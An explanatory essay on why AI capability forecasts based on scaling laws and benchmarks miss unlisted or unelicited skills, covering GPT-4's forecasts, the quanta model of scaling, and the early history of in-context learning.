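# Unanticipated AI capabilities and the limits of forecasting only what is measured

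## What a capability forecast predicts, and the ways a capability can surprise

A capability forecast is a prediction, made before a developer trains an AI model, of the model's score on a named task. A capability here means something a model can do reliably over a stated range of inputs, given suitable prompting or tools. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, want such forecasts because a single training run can cost many millions of dollars. People who plan safety measures want to know what a model will be able to do before anyone builds it. Some forecasts have been very accurate, but large models have also turned out to do things that nobody had thought to forecast. Accuracy on the chosen tasks may imply little about other tasks.

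### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, a training program runs the network over an enormous body of text. After each prediction, it slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the actual next token would get a higher probability in a similar context. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares this to autocomplete. Nobody programs the network to translate or do arithmetic, so any skill it has at either is a by-product of predicting text.

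Loss measures how badly a model's predictions miss. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69, and if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text outside the training set, expressed in nats per token. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

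Loss falls smoothly as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula:

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here p is the number of weights, or parameters, and d is the amount of training data. The loss cannot fall below ε at any scale, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit ε and the other four constants to measured losses. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is roughly proportional to p times d. Each compute budget therefore has a best split between size and data, and at that split the gap between the loss and ε shrinks as a power of compute. A fitted curve like this is called a scaling law.

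Scale alone can greatly change what a model is useful for. Bowman recounts that OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 20,000 times more compute than the original GPT but almost the same design. The original could label short texts but generally could not write coherent ones, while GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks.

Users generally want translations, working programs or correct answers rather than a low loss for its own sake. Researchers call these downstream tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for a task and a rule for scoring the answers. HumanEval is an important benchmark in the history of forecasting. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote its 164 programming problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem describes a short Python function for the model to write and includes an average of 7.7 unit tests to check the result.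 The score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests.

Every benchmark score also depends on elicitation, the method testers use to bring out what a model can do. A freshly pretrained model continues text, so a tester might get a translation from it by typing "The French word for 'cat' is". Testers can also put worked examples in the prompt. If the model then does a new task without any change to its weights, that is called in-context learning. Testers can also connect the model to tools or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

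### Making a forecast

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 was OpenAI's largest language model when it was released in March 2023. Tuning it by trial and error would have been too expensive, so the company wanted to predict its performance in advance.

A forecaster begins by naming a task. OpenAI named two: predicting the next token in its internal code, which was not in the training data, and solving HumanEval problems.

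The choice of scoring rule can also determine whether there is any trend to extrapolate. OpenAI used plain loss for the internal code and the average logarithm of the pass rate for HumanEval. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined each stage of the calculation used to score multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the answer options, the share of questions with such a close correlation dropped to 40%. Marking each question simply right or wrong weakened the link further. These later scores are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities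 of the wrong answers, which shift with scale.

The forecaster then trains a series of small models by the same recipe as the large one and tests them. The requirement to use the same recipe is hard to meet. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, they could see no scaling law. They needed 256 combinations to find an accurate one.

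After that it is a matter of fitting a curve and extending it. For loss OpenAI used

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the floor. For HumanEval it used

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log r(C)] = \alpha C^{-\beta}$$

where r is the pass rate and the average runs over a set P of problems.

The largest runs used to forecast GPT-4's loss had 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and the largest used to forecast its HumanEval performance had 1,000 times less. The report describes these gaps as "at most" 10,000 and 1,000 times, which taken literally would allow runs nearly as large as GPT-4, but its abstract says the small models used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The smallest runs used far less, and Bowman puts the full span of the loss plot at a factor of ten billion.

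Both forecasts were largely accurate. OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after the training run began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to the predicted curve. It registered the HumanEval forecast before training ended, using only information available before the run. For this forecast, it set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well small models did on them. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

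This result is impressive but fairly narrow. The fit used only problems that every model in the series had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate too close to zero cannot be estimated. The result also may not generalize. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar formula on Pythia, a family of public models, using a benchmark of grade-school math problems. Whether they scored models on one attempt or a hundred, their forecasts were reliable only when the largest training run used for the fit was within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. OpenAI had managed a factor of 1,000. Better engineering or the choice of problems may explain the difference. Outsiders can hardly tell, because OpenAI described GPT-4's data and training only in outline and withheld the model's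 size, its training compute and the details of how the dataset was built.

All of this fits into one line:

$$\hat{S} = F(T, R, C)$$

The predicted score Ŝ is a function of the task T (with its scoring rule), the recipe R (data, architecture, settings, any further training, and the method of elicitation) and the compute C. T is an input, so the forecaster has to supply it.

Work since GPT-4 has improved F without changing this. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple in 130 experiments and found that accuracy Q on twelve benchmarks, HumanEval among them, follows

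$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

once they had corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Extended to runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, the curves missed by about two percentage points on average, and by over five on grade-school mathematics. Going straight from compute to accuracy also beat the older route through an intermediate loss, where errors compounded: the mean relative error was about 2% against more than 6%. But A and α are different for every benchmark, and somebody has to fit them on that benchmark's results. They depend on the recipe as well. When the team trained on C4, a collection of web text, instead of a mixture with code and mathematics in it, scores on the coding and mathematics tests fell back to roughly chance.

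*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that extrapolates from a model's token-level losses and its accuracy so far on a task. Across 66 tasks, the mean error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard logistic curve. The network also worked on tasks it had not seen in training, but a user still has to supply the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) can replace test scores with expert solutions, but these must be solutions to a task that somebody has picked. A forecaster could feed in a thousand tasks, but someone would still have to write them down.

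### Four kinds of surprise

When people say that a model's abilities came as a surprise, they may mean any of four things:

- A listed capability arrives at an unexpected time or level. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted language models' scores on two tasks for each of the next four years, and by the summer of 2022 the real scores had substantially passed the consensus for 2024, as Bowman reports.
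- A capability is unlisted, meaning that it was no forecast's target when the developer trained the model. GPT-3 turned out to write simple Python programs although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to write code, as Chen and colleagues found in early tests.
- A capability is present but nobody has elicited it. GPT-3 did better on hard problems when users asked it to write out its reasoning, which researchers discovered, according to Bowman, only several months after the model's wide release.
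- Somebody adds a capability after training, by fine-tuning or with tools. Further training on public code took a GPT model from 0% to 28.8% on HumanEval in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

These kinds of surprise call for different remedies. The 2021 forecasters had a sound list of capabilities to predict, but their numbers were far too low, despite access to experts, plenty of evidence and a cash incentive. GPT-4 produced a similar surprise on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. The task was a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, and OpenAI offered it as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. The reversal might have been predicted with a better curve, since the task and the scoring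 rule were already in place.

Nobody could have forecast a HumanEval score for GPT-3's programming ability, however good their methods, because HumanEval did not exist when OpenAI trained the model.

A capability is "unlisted" only relative to a particular date and group. Writing Python from a description was a discovery in GPT-3, but by the time of GPT-4, OpenAI had chosen that task to demonstrate its forecasting. Lists also differ between groups. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, by an outside forecaster, reviews an earlier prediction that the model would have a loss of 1.87 per word. The forecaster had also fitted a line relating loss to results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and used GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% to estimate its loss at about 1.85. MMLU was therefore on this forecaster's list, while the forecasts that OpenAI described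 concerned its own code and HumanEval. Companies may also keep private lists, so an outsider who calls a capability unlisted can usually mean only that it was missing from the published ones.

Finding a capability late also does not show that nobody expected it. In *GPT-4*, the web page that announced the model, OpenAI wrote that it was "constantly discovering new and exciting tasks" that the model could handle. Some of these may have surprised the staff, while others may have been tasks that everyone assumed the model could do but nobody had tried. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI found this out by testing the trained model, but a lawyer who had watched earlier models improve could reasonably have expected a big jump. The date of a discovery depends on when somebody tested for the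 capability, so showing that it was unexpected requires a record of what people believed beforehand, and such records are rare. Bowman knew of no precise evaluation of how accurate technology researchers' forecasts have been, which is a good reason to value the 2021 competition even though it covered just two tasks.

Capabilities that nobody has elicited make a measured score too low by an unknown amount. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, their fine-tuned model, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, but that at least one attempt in a hundred worked for 70.2% of the problems. The weights were the same in both cases. A user can benefit from the extra attempts only to the extent that someone can pick out a working program. A version with additional fine-tuning solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used unit tests to choose from a hundred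 attempts. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%.

Commercial post-training, the fine-tuning a company does before release, doesn't guarantee good elicitation either. On one task where pretrained models are far better than human annotators, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found that neither prompting with the humans' labels nor commercial post-training made full use of the ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), citing earlier studies, notes that differences in post-training also help explain why models with similar training compute can score so differently. A forecast that leaves elicitation out of R may therefore fail even if its curve is right.

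The line between eliciting a capability and adding one is less clear than the list above suggests. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that can add. A user explains in the prompt, at length and with demonstrations, how to multiply by repeated addition, and the model then multiplies. They regard it as an open theoretical problem whether the prompt revealed an ability or taught one.

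Codex is an easier case. Chen and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of code and were surprised that starting from a pretrained GPT model gave no better final results than starting from scratch, though training was faster. If the coding ability had already been latent in GPT, pretraining should have helped more. The researchers guessed that the code dataset was so large that it outweighed whatever the model had learned before. Either way, most of Codex's ability on HumanEval seems to have come from the new data.

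### Three definitions of a capability

People sometimes disagree about whether a model has a new capability because they define "capability" differently. Anwar and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed definition, and they set out three candidates.

Under the domain definition, a model f has a capability g over a domain A if it behaves approximately like g on everything in A, or $f|_A \approx g$. For example, g might be addition and A the integers. Forecasters work with something close to this, because a benchmark is in effect a sample from A. The definition explains how GPT-3 could write Python programs and still score 0% on HumanEval, since it had the capability over very simple descriptions but not over harder ones. Changing g or widening A slightly gives another capability, and no list of domains is ever complete. A model may also fail on parts of a domain that looks uniform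 to a person. Anwar and colleagues mention a counting task on which GPT-4 did much worse when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, so "can count to a hundred" would have been a bad description of what it could do.

Researchers can also define a capability by the computation inside the network. On this view, a model can add if it contains a circuit, meaning a connected part of the network, that can carry out addition, whether or not that circuit is active on a given input. A capability is new when training builds the circuit. If GPT-3 already had the circuits for step-by-step reasoning when its training ended, the researchers who found the right prompt months later discovered a capability it already had. Fine-tuning adds a capability only if it builds a circuit rather than switching on an existing one, so the question about multiplication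 has a definite answer in principle. Answering it requires finding the circuit, and Anwar and colleagues warn that technical problems with doing so may limit the definition's use.

The latent-factor definition comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. Psychologists give many people many tests and look for a few underlying factors that account for most of the differences in scores. Researchers can do the same with a population of language models, and the factors they extract are the capabilities. Far fewer things count as new on this definition. If a model passes an exam that no model has taken before, and its score is about what would be expected from the known factors, it has only applied existing capabilities to a new task. A forecaster with good estimates of the factors might have predicted the result.

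But factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that every model has to the same degree, and it can barely detect one that has appeared in only one model so far. Anwar and colleagues add that the factors may not correspond to anything people would naturally call a capability, and that naming them could give developers false beliefs about their own models.

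## Why a smooth trend in general loss does not reveal specific capabilities

GPT-4's loss matched OpenAI's forecast, but its result on Hindsight Neglect was a surprise. A year before GPT-4's release, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this combination is typical. Developers can predict a large model's general loss, but not its specific capabilities, the inputs people will give it or the outputs it will produce. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, which trains such models, were concerned that companies keep building bigger models because predictable loss makes it less risky to spend millions of dollars on them, and then have to decide whether to release them without knowing everything they can do.

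They wanted to add the complete picture, and did not present the individual points as new. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already warned that a list of current and planned applications cannot cover everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

### Four features of large models

Ganguli and colleagues call the predictable part "smooth general capability scaling", meaning that loss follows a scaling law and lower loss tends to go with better average results across many tasks.

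Performance on one particular task may behave very differently, which they call abrupt, specific capability scaling. They give three examples:

- Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, 80%.
- On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%. The 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.
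- When Google roughly doubled a program-writing model from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

In the researchers' experience, such jumps happen on a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. That evidence was anecdotal, but later surveys also found irregular trends. Bowman reports that on BIG-Bench, a broad collection of 202 language tasks, scores rise with scale overall, but on individual tasks they may climb gradually, jump, stay level, fall or fluctuate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend. Researchers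 still dispute how many of the jumps are caused by the scoring rule.

A jump may also come from combining skills that improve gradually, as Anwar and colleagues explain. If a task requires ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task 11% of the time, and at 95% per step it will succeed 60% of the time. Someone who knew the ten steps could forecast the jump by tracking each of them, but for many capabilities of interest, nobody is likely to have an accurate breakdown of the steps.

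The other two features concern a model's inputs and outputs. A large model accepts text on any subject, so an ability, or even a whole area of competence, may remain unknown until someone happens to enter a prompt that reveals it. Ganguli and colleagues call this feature "open-ended inputs and domains".

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" calls a model's outputs open-ended because its response is hard to predict even when the input is fixed. When the researchers asked a 52-billion-parameter assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got several of the facts wrong. The toxicity of generated text, as scored by an automatic detector, rose smoothly with model size, so lower loss had not made the text less toxic. Other outputs are hard to score at all. The researchers published over three thousand imitation poems by a large model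 and were informally impressed by some of them, but they had no official measure of the poems' quality and therefore no score to forecast.

Abrupt scaling and open-ended inputs are easy to confuse. Abrupt scaling affects when listed capabilities appear, while open-ended inputs leave room for capabilities that no one listed. Ganguli and colleagues intended both claims, and they write in a footnote that "the presence of unmeasured tasks is part of our thesis".

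### The arithmetic of an average

Their explanation for how smooth and abrupt trends can coexist takes one sentence: any specific task is a tiny slice of the model's output distribution, so it can change rapidly while the whole stays smooth. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. The point is easy to make exact. Sort all the tokens in the test text into kinds, according to what a model needs to know or do to predict them. If kind i makes up a share w of the tokens and has average loss L, the general loss is

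$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

and if only one kind changes, the general loss changes by

$$\Delta L = w_i \, \Delta L_i.$$

Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten million. Before the model has the skill, it gives the correct token a probability of 1%, and afterwards 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from about 4.6 to 0.1 nats, a drop of 4.5. For the purposes of that skill, the model has gone from nearly useless to reliable. The general loss has fallen by

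$$10^{-7} \times 4.5 = 4.5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ nats}.$$

No scaling fit is nearly precise enough to reveal a skill that affects, on average, only one token in ten million. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports an unusually good fit on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. If the fit were perfect, multiplying the gap between each model's loss and the estimated floor by the appropriate power of the model's size would always give the same number. The results varied by only 0.8%. But even if the gap were just 0.1 nats, 0.8% of it would be 0.0008 nats, which is nearly 1,800 times the skill's effect on average loss.

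By the same arithmetic, an improvement of 0.01 nats in general loss would be enough to account for about 22,000 skills of this size. But the improvement might also have come from slightly better guesses at common words. A forecaster who correctly predicts it still doesn't know which rare skills the model gained, or whether rare skills contributed at all.

A skill this rare in ordinary text can still matter a great deal, because users don't ask for tasks in proportion to their frequency on the web. A bookkeeper, for example, may need arithmetic all day. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) tries to correct for this by weighting tokens so that the loss tracks a chosen downstream task more closely, but someone still has to choose the task.

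This argument has limits. A skill that helped with one token in a thousand would lower the general loss by 0.0045 nats, which a careful fit could detect. Very broad abilities sometimes change the loss visibly, and researchers have linked one sudden drop during training to the mechanisms behind in-context learning. The arithmetic shows only that a narrow skill could appear abruptly without a visible change in the curve, and whether models learn this way is an empirical question.

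### Many separate skills, one smooth curve

The best-developed account on which they do is by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list. Their model makes three assumptions:

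- A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends on which ones it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which quanta help prediction follow a power law, so a few are useful constantly and a very large number are useful rarely.

In symbols, the quantum ranked k is the relevant one for a randomly chosen token with probability

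$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1), the sum of all the terms in the numerator, makes the probabilities add up to one. For simplicity, let the average loss on the relevant tokens be b before the network learns a quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has a general loss of

$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

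This is the earlier weighted sum with specific weights. Approximating the sum over unlearned quanta with an integral gives a power law in n, even though the model learns each quantum in a single step.

This becomes a scaling law if each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta is then proportional to the model's size N, and the gap to the floor shrinks as N to the power −α. Limited data gives a different exponent. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, the rarest one it can learn from D examples has a rank proportional to D to the power 1/(α+1), and the gap shrinks as D to the power −α/(α+1). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends this reasoning to training runs that repeat the same text. Repetition adds no new rare skills to the text, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there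 is.

Michaud and colleagues checked that the mechanism works on an artificial problem. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label naming one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, without being told which three. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so some were much more common than others. As the researchers increased the size of the network or the amount of data, the network went from failing to succeeding on one subtask after another, roughly in order of frequency, while the mean loss fell along a smooth power law.

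Real language models have a much smaller exponent. For Pythia, the researchers measured α at about 0.083. If the quanta model is right, a network with twice the parameters has twice as many quanta, but the gap between its loss and the floor is less than 6% smaller. Halving the gap would take over 4,000 times as many quanta. So a small, predictable fall in loss may accompany a great deal of new learning.

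The formula does not describe what any quantum does. If the quantum ranked one million were adding three-digit numbers and the next were recognising some obscure verse form, swapping them would not change the curve. The curve therefore determines how much a network has learned, but not which skills it has learned.

Under the second assumption, however, someone with a complete ranked list of quanta could use n to identify exactly which ones a future model would have. This makes Michaud and colleagues hopeful that people could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. But this method works only for a capability that someone has already thought of.

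The ranking may also not hold strictly in practice. Around rank one million, neighbouring quanta differ in frequency by only about one part in a million, so learning one instead of its neighbour would give a network practically the same loss. Small random differences in training could determine which one it learned.

### How well the assumptions hold up

The smoothness of real scaling laws is only weak evidence for quanta, because other theories predict it too. Anwar and colleagues describe two that don't require separate skills. One treats learning as interpolation over a smooth surface on which the data lie, and the other derives the power law from the mathematics of a simpler class of learning methods. The artificial problem doesn't settle whether the quanta theory is right either, because the researchers built it to satisfy their own assumptions.

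Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about ten million tokens of real text. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as their theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum, or discrete unit of what a model learns. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, but they acknowledge that a simpler explanation might be that learning is fundamentally gradual. They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. They also left the largest of the seven models out of the fit because it did not follow the trend.

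Their test of the power law in frequencies was fairly rough. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those on which the model seemed to use the same parts of the network. Many groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall off with rank at a slope of about −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

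Later work has kept the general picture but revised the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It offers alternatives that do better in some respects, but does not claim that any of them fully describes scaling. The original model also treats quanta as independent, although some skills surely depend on others. Anwar and colleagues similarly criticize scaling theories in general for mostly ignoring the hierarchical structure of language.

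Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) provide more direct evidence of separate skills in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They trained a small network of 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on each output digit. Grouping digits with similar loss curves separated them by place value but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. Even in the best group, only 51% of the digits involved a carry. They then split each change in loss into contributions from the weights' movement in different directions. Grouping by these contributions produced a group in which 97% of the digits involved a carry. Over a third of these groups showed a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, while grouping by the ordinary loss revealed none.

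A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for various grammatical constructions. These networks are tiny by current standards, and the method needs frequent snapshots of the weights, which may be impractical for large models. The breakthroughs also occurred during one training run, whereas capability forecasts usually compare finished models of different sizes. Still, this is good evidence that an average can change smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly.

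*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a sudden improvement on a task might reflect one reusable computation or several partial ones acquired together. In either case, and even if every skill improves gradually, the general loss does not reveal specific capabilities, because it is a weighted average and its parts cannot be worked out from the average alone.

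### Can two models have the same loss and different skills?

One line of research seems to suggest that general loss does reveal specific capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues called the perplexity-capability correspondence. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) According to this finding, models trained on the same data to equal loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or settings. Lourie and colleagues add that this holds even for capabilities that are hard to know in advance.

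If this is right, the loss determines what a model can do for a given body of training text. That fits the quanta model quite well, since the text determines the ranking and the loss determines how far down it a model has got. It may also explain why *Capability Salience Vector* found different task results among models with the same validation loss, if their training data differed.

But the correspondence between loss and capabilities is of limited use to a forecaster. Someone who has tested one model can infer what another with the same loss will do, but no model trained on that text has yet reached the loss expected of the next frontier model, so there is no model to compare it with.

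There is also evidence that general loss corresponds imperfectly to specific capabilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a public language model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last layers with random weights and trained it again on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. They did this 80 times, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in training. The distribution of final training losses had a single smooth peak, but the MMLU scores fell into two clusters. One cluster scored close to 0%, because those models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The split remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU questions instead of accuracy. With a model three times the size, every run scored around the 25% guessing level or above.

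So models trained on the same data to nearly the same general loss can have different abilities. This is limited evidence, because the models differed mostly in whether they gave a valid answer, and the researchers had damaged them before retraining them. The split also disappeared at larger scale. It seems most likely that loss and training data together determine a large model's well-established skills, and that chance affects the skills it is only just able to learn. A developer who trains a single frontier model would not know which skills depended on chance.

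### The evidence for unlisted capabilities

The best-known examples in *Predictability and Surprise* are the graphs for addition, MMLU and program writing, which plot scores on fixed tests against model size. They are good evidence that extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong answer about when these abilities appear, but they cannot show that a model has abilities nobody had thought to test. For that, the paper relies on two experiments and an anecdote, which have attracted less attention.

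In the first experiment, Ganguli and colleagues used language models to recommend films. The data consisted of about a million ratings, from 1 to 5, by some 6,000 people. The prompt gave a person's age, gender and occupation and a list of their earlier ratings, followed by the title of another film. The researchers then calculated an average rating from the probabilities the model gave to each of the five numbers. They measured the typical error, as a root mean square, on 10,000 ratings:

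| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Each film's average rating | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

Nobody had trained the models to do this, and people rarely used large language models for it at the time. The researchers called the results surprising, although they had picked films partly because they had noticed the models knew a lot about them. Performance also improved smoothly with model size. By extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need 800 trillion parameters, over 4,000 times as many as GPT-3, to match the best specialised system. An ability can therefore improve gradually and still be on nobody's list, and once somebody had identified this one, they could forecast it in the ordinary way.

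The second experiment asked language models to predict whether defendants would reoffend, a task that the researchers think no language model should perform. COMPAS, a commercial algorithm, estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime within two years. The news organisation ProPublica had published data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and had found the COMPAS scores inaccurate and racially biased. Ganguli and colleagues gave the models a short description of each defendant, covering sex, age, the charge and any criminal record, and asked whether the person would reoffend. Each prompt began with 50 solved examples. They took as the answer whichever of "Yes" and "No" the model assigned the higher probability, and they used versions of the prompt with and without the defendant's race.

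Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest language model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. COMPAS's false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were predicted to, was 1.92 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when the prompt included it. The model produced fewer false positives than COMPAS for both groups.

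This is a better example of an unlisted capability, because it seems unlikely that anyone had tried to forecast how well a general language model would predict reoffending. It is also a modest one, since a coin toss would be right half the time and an earlier study found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice did about as well as COMPAS from the same descriptions. Ganguli and colleagues stress that the data also contain measurement errors. They add that large models probably have many other undiscovered skills that are harmful or biased. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from one hand-picked task how many there are or how serious they might be.

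The anecdote is about AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 to narrate adventures. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, so a product apparently built for one purpose gave them access to the general model. Ganguli and colleagues cite a tweet by Nick Walton, the game's creator, who had noticed people using the game to test GPT-3. Walton considered this a poor test, partly because the first response to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2. The case is weak evidence that GPT-3 had abilities unknown to OpenAI, which had already tested the model on a wide range of tasks, but much better evidence that an application's intended use does not limit what the underlying model can do.

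## In-context learning: what was foreseen and what was not

In-context learning, the usual example of an AI capability that arrived without warning, was partly foreseen. OpenAI's researchers had described it in outline before they trained GPT-3, and they expected it to grow with scale, but they did not foresee everything people would manage to do with it.

Suppose someone gives a large language model the following text:

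```
br!ea.d = bread
w;ind-ow = window
g/ard!en =
```

The model will probably continue with "garden". The prompt contains no instruction to remove stray punctuation, and nobody has adjusted the model's weights. Two examples are enough for it to pick up the task. With a different prompt, the same model would translate or answer trivia questions. Researchers call a prompt with several worked examples few-shot, one with a single example one-shot, and one with only an instruction zero-shot.

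### The record from GPT-2 to GPT-3

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, speculated that a large enough language model would begin to infer and perform tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because doing so would help it predict that text. For example, a writer might quote a French saying and then translate it into English, and a model that has learned this pattern will predict the translation better. In principle, a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also perform the tasks embedded in it as well as possible, because the words that complete those tasks are part of the text. The researchers didn't know whether training would get anywhere near that point. They collected about 8 million web pages on as wide a range of subjects as they could to gather such demonstrations, and trained models of four sizes,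 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Some of their tests used few-shot prompts, though they didn't use the term. To get a translation, they gave the model pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2, the largest of the four models, translated badly. It scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It scored 5 from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

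The model was little better at summarising news articles. The researchers prompted it by adding "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after the text, and the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the cue, the average score dropped by 6.4 points, so the cue clearly had an effect. Performance across tasks also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size.

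When Radford and colleagues wrote that the translation result "was surprising to us", they meant that they had not expected the model to know any useful amount of French. They had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte dataset. Earlier research on translation without paired examples had typically used about 500 times as much. The remark is not an admission that in-context learning surprised them, because they had set out to test whether the model could pick up a task from its prompt.

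"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" described GPT-2's performance without task-specific training as "far from use-able" in practice and outlined plans to investigate fine-tuning on standard benchmarks next. This suggests that the researchers did not yet expect prompting to replace fine-tuning.

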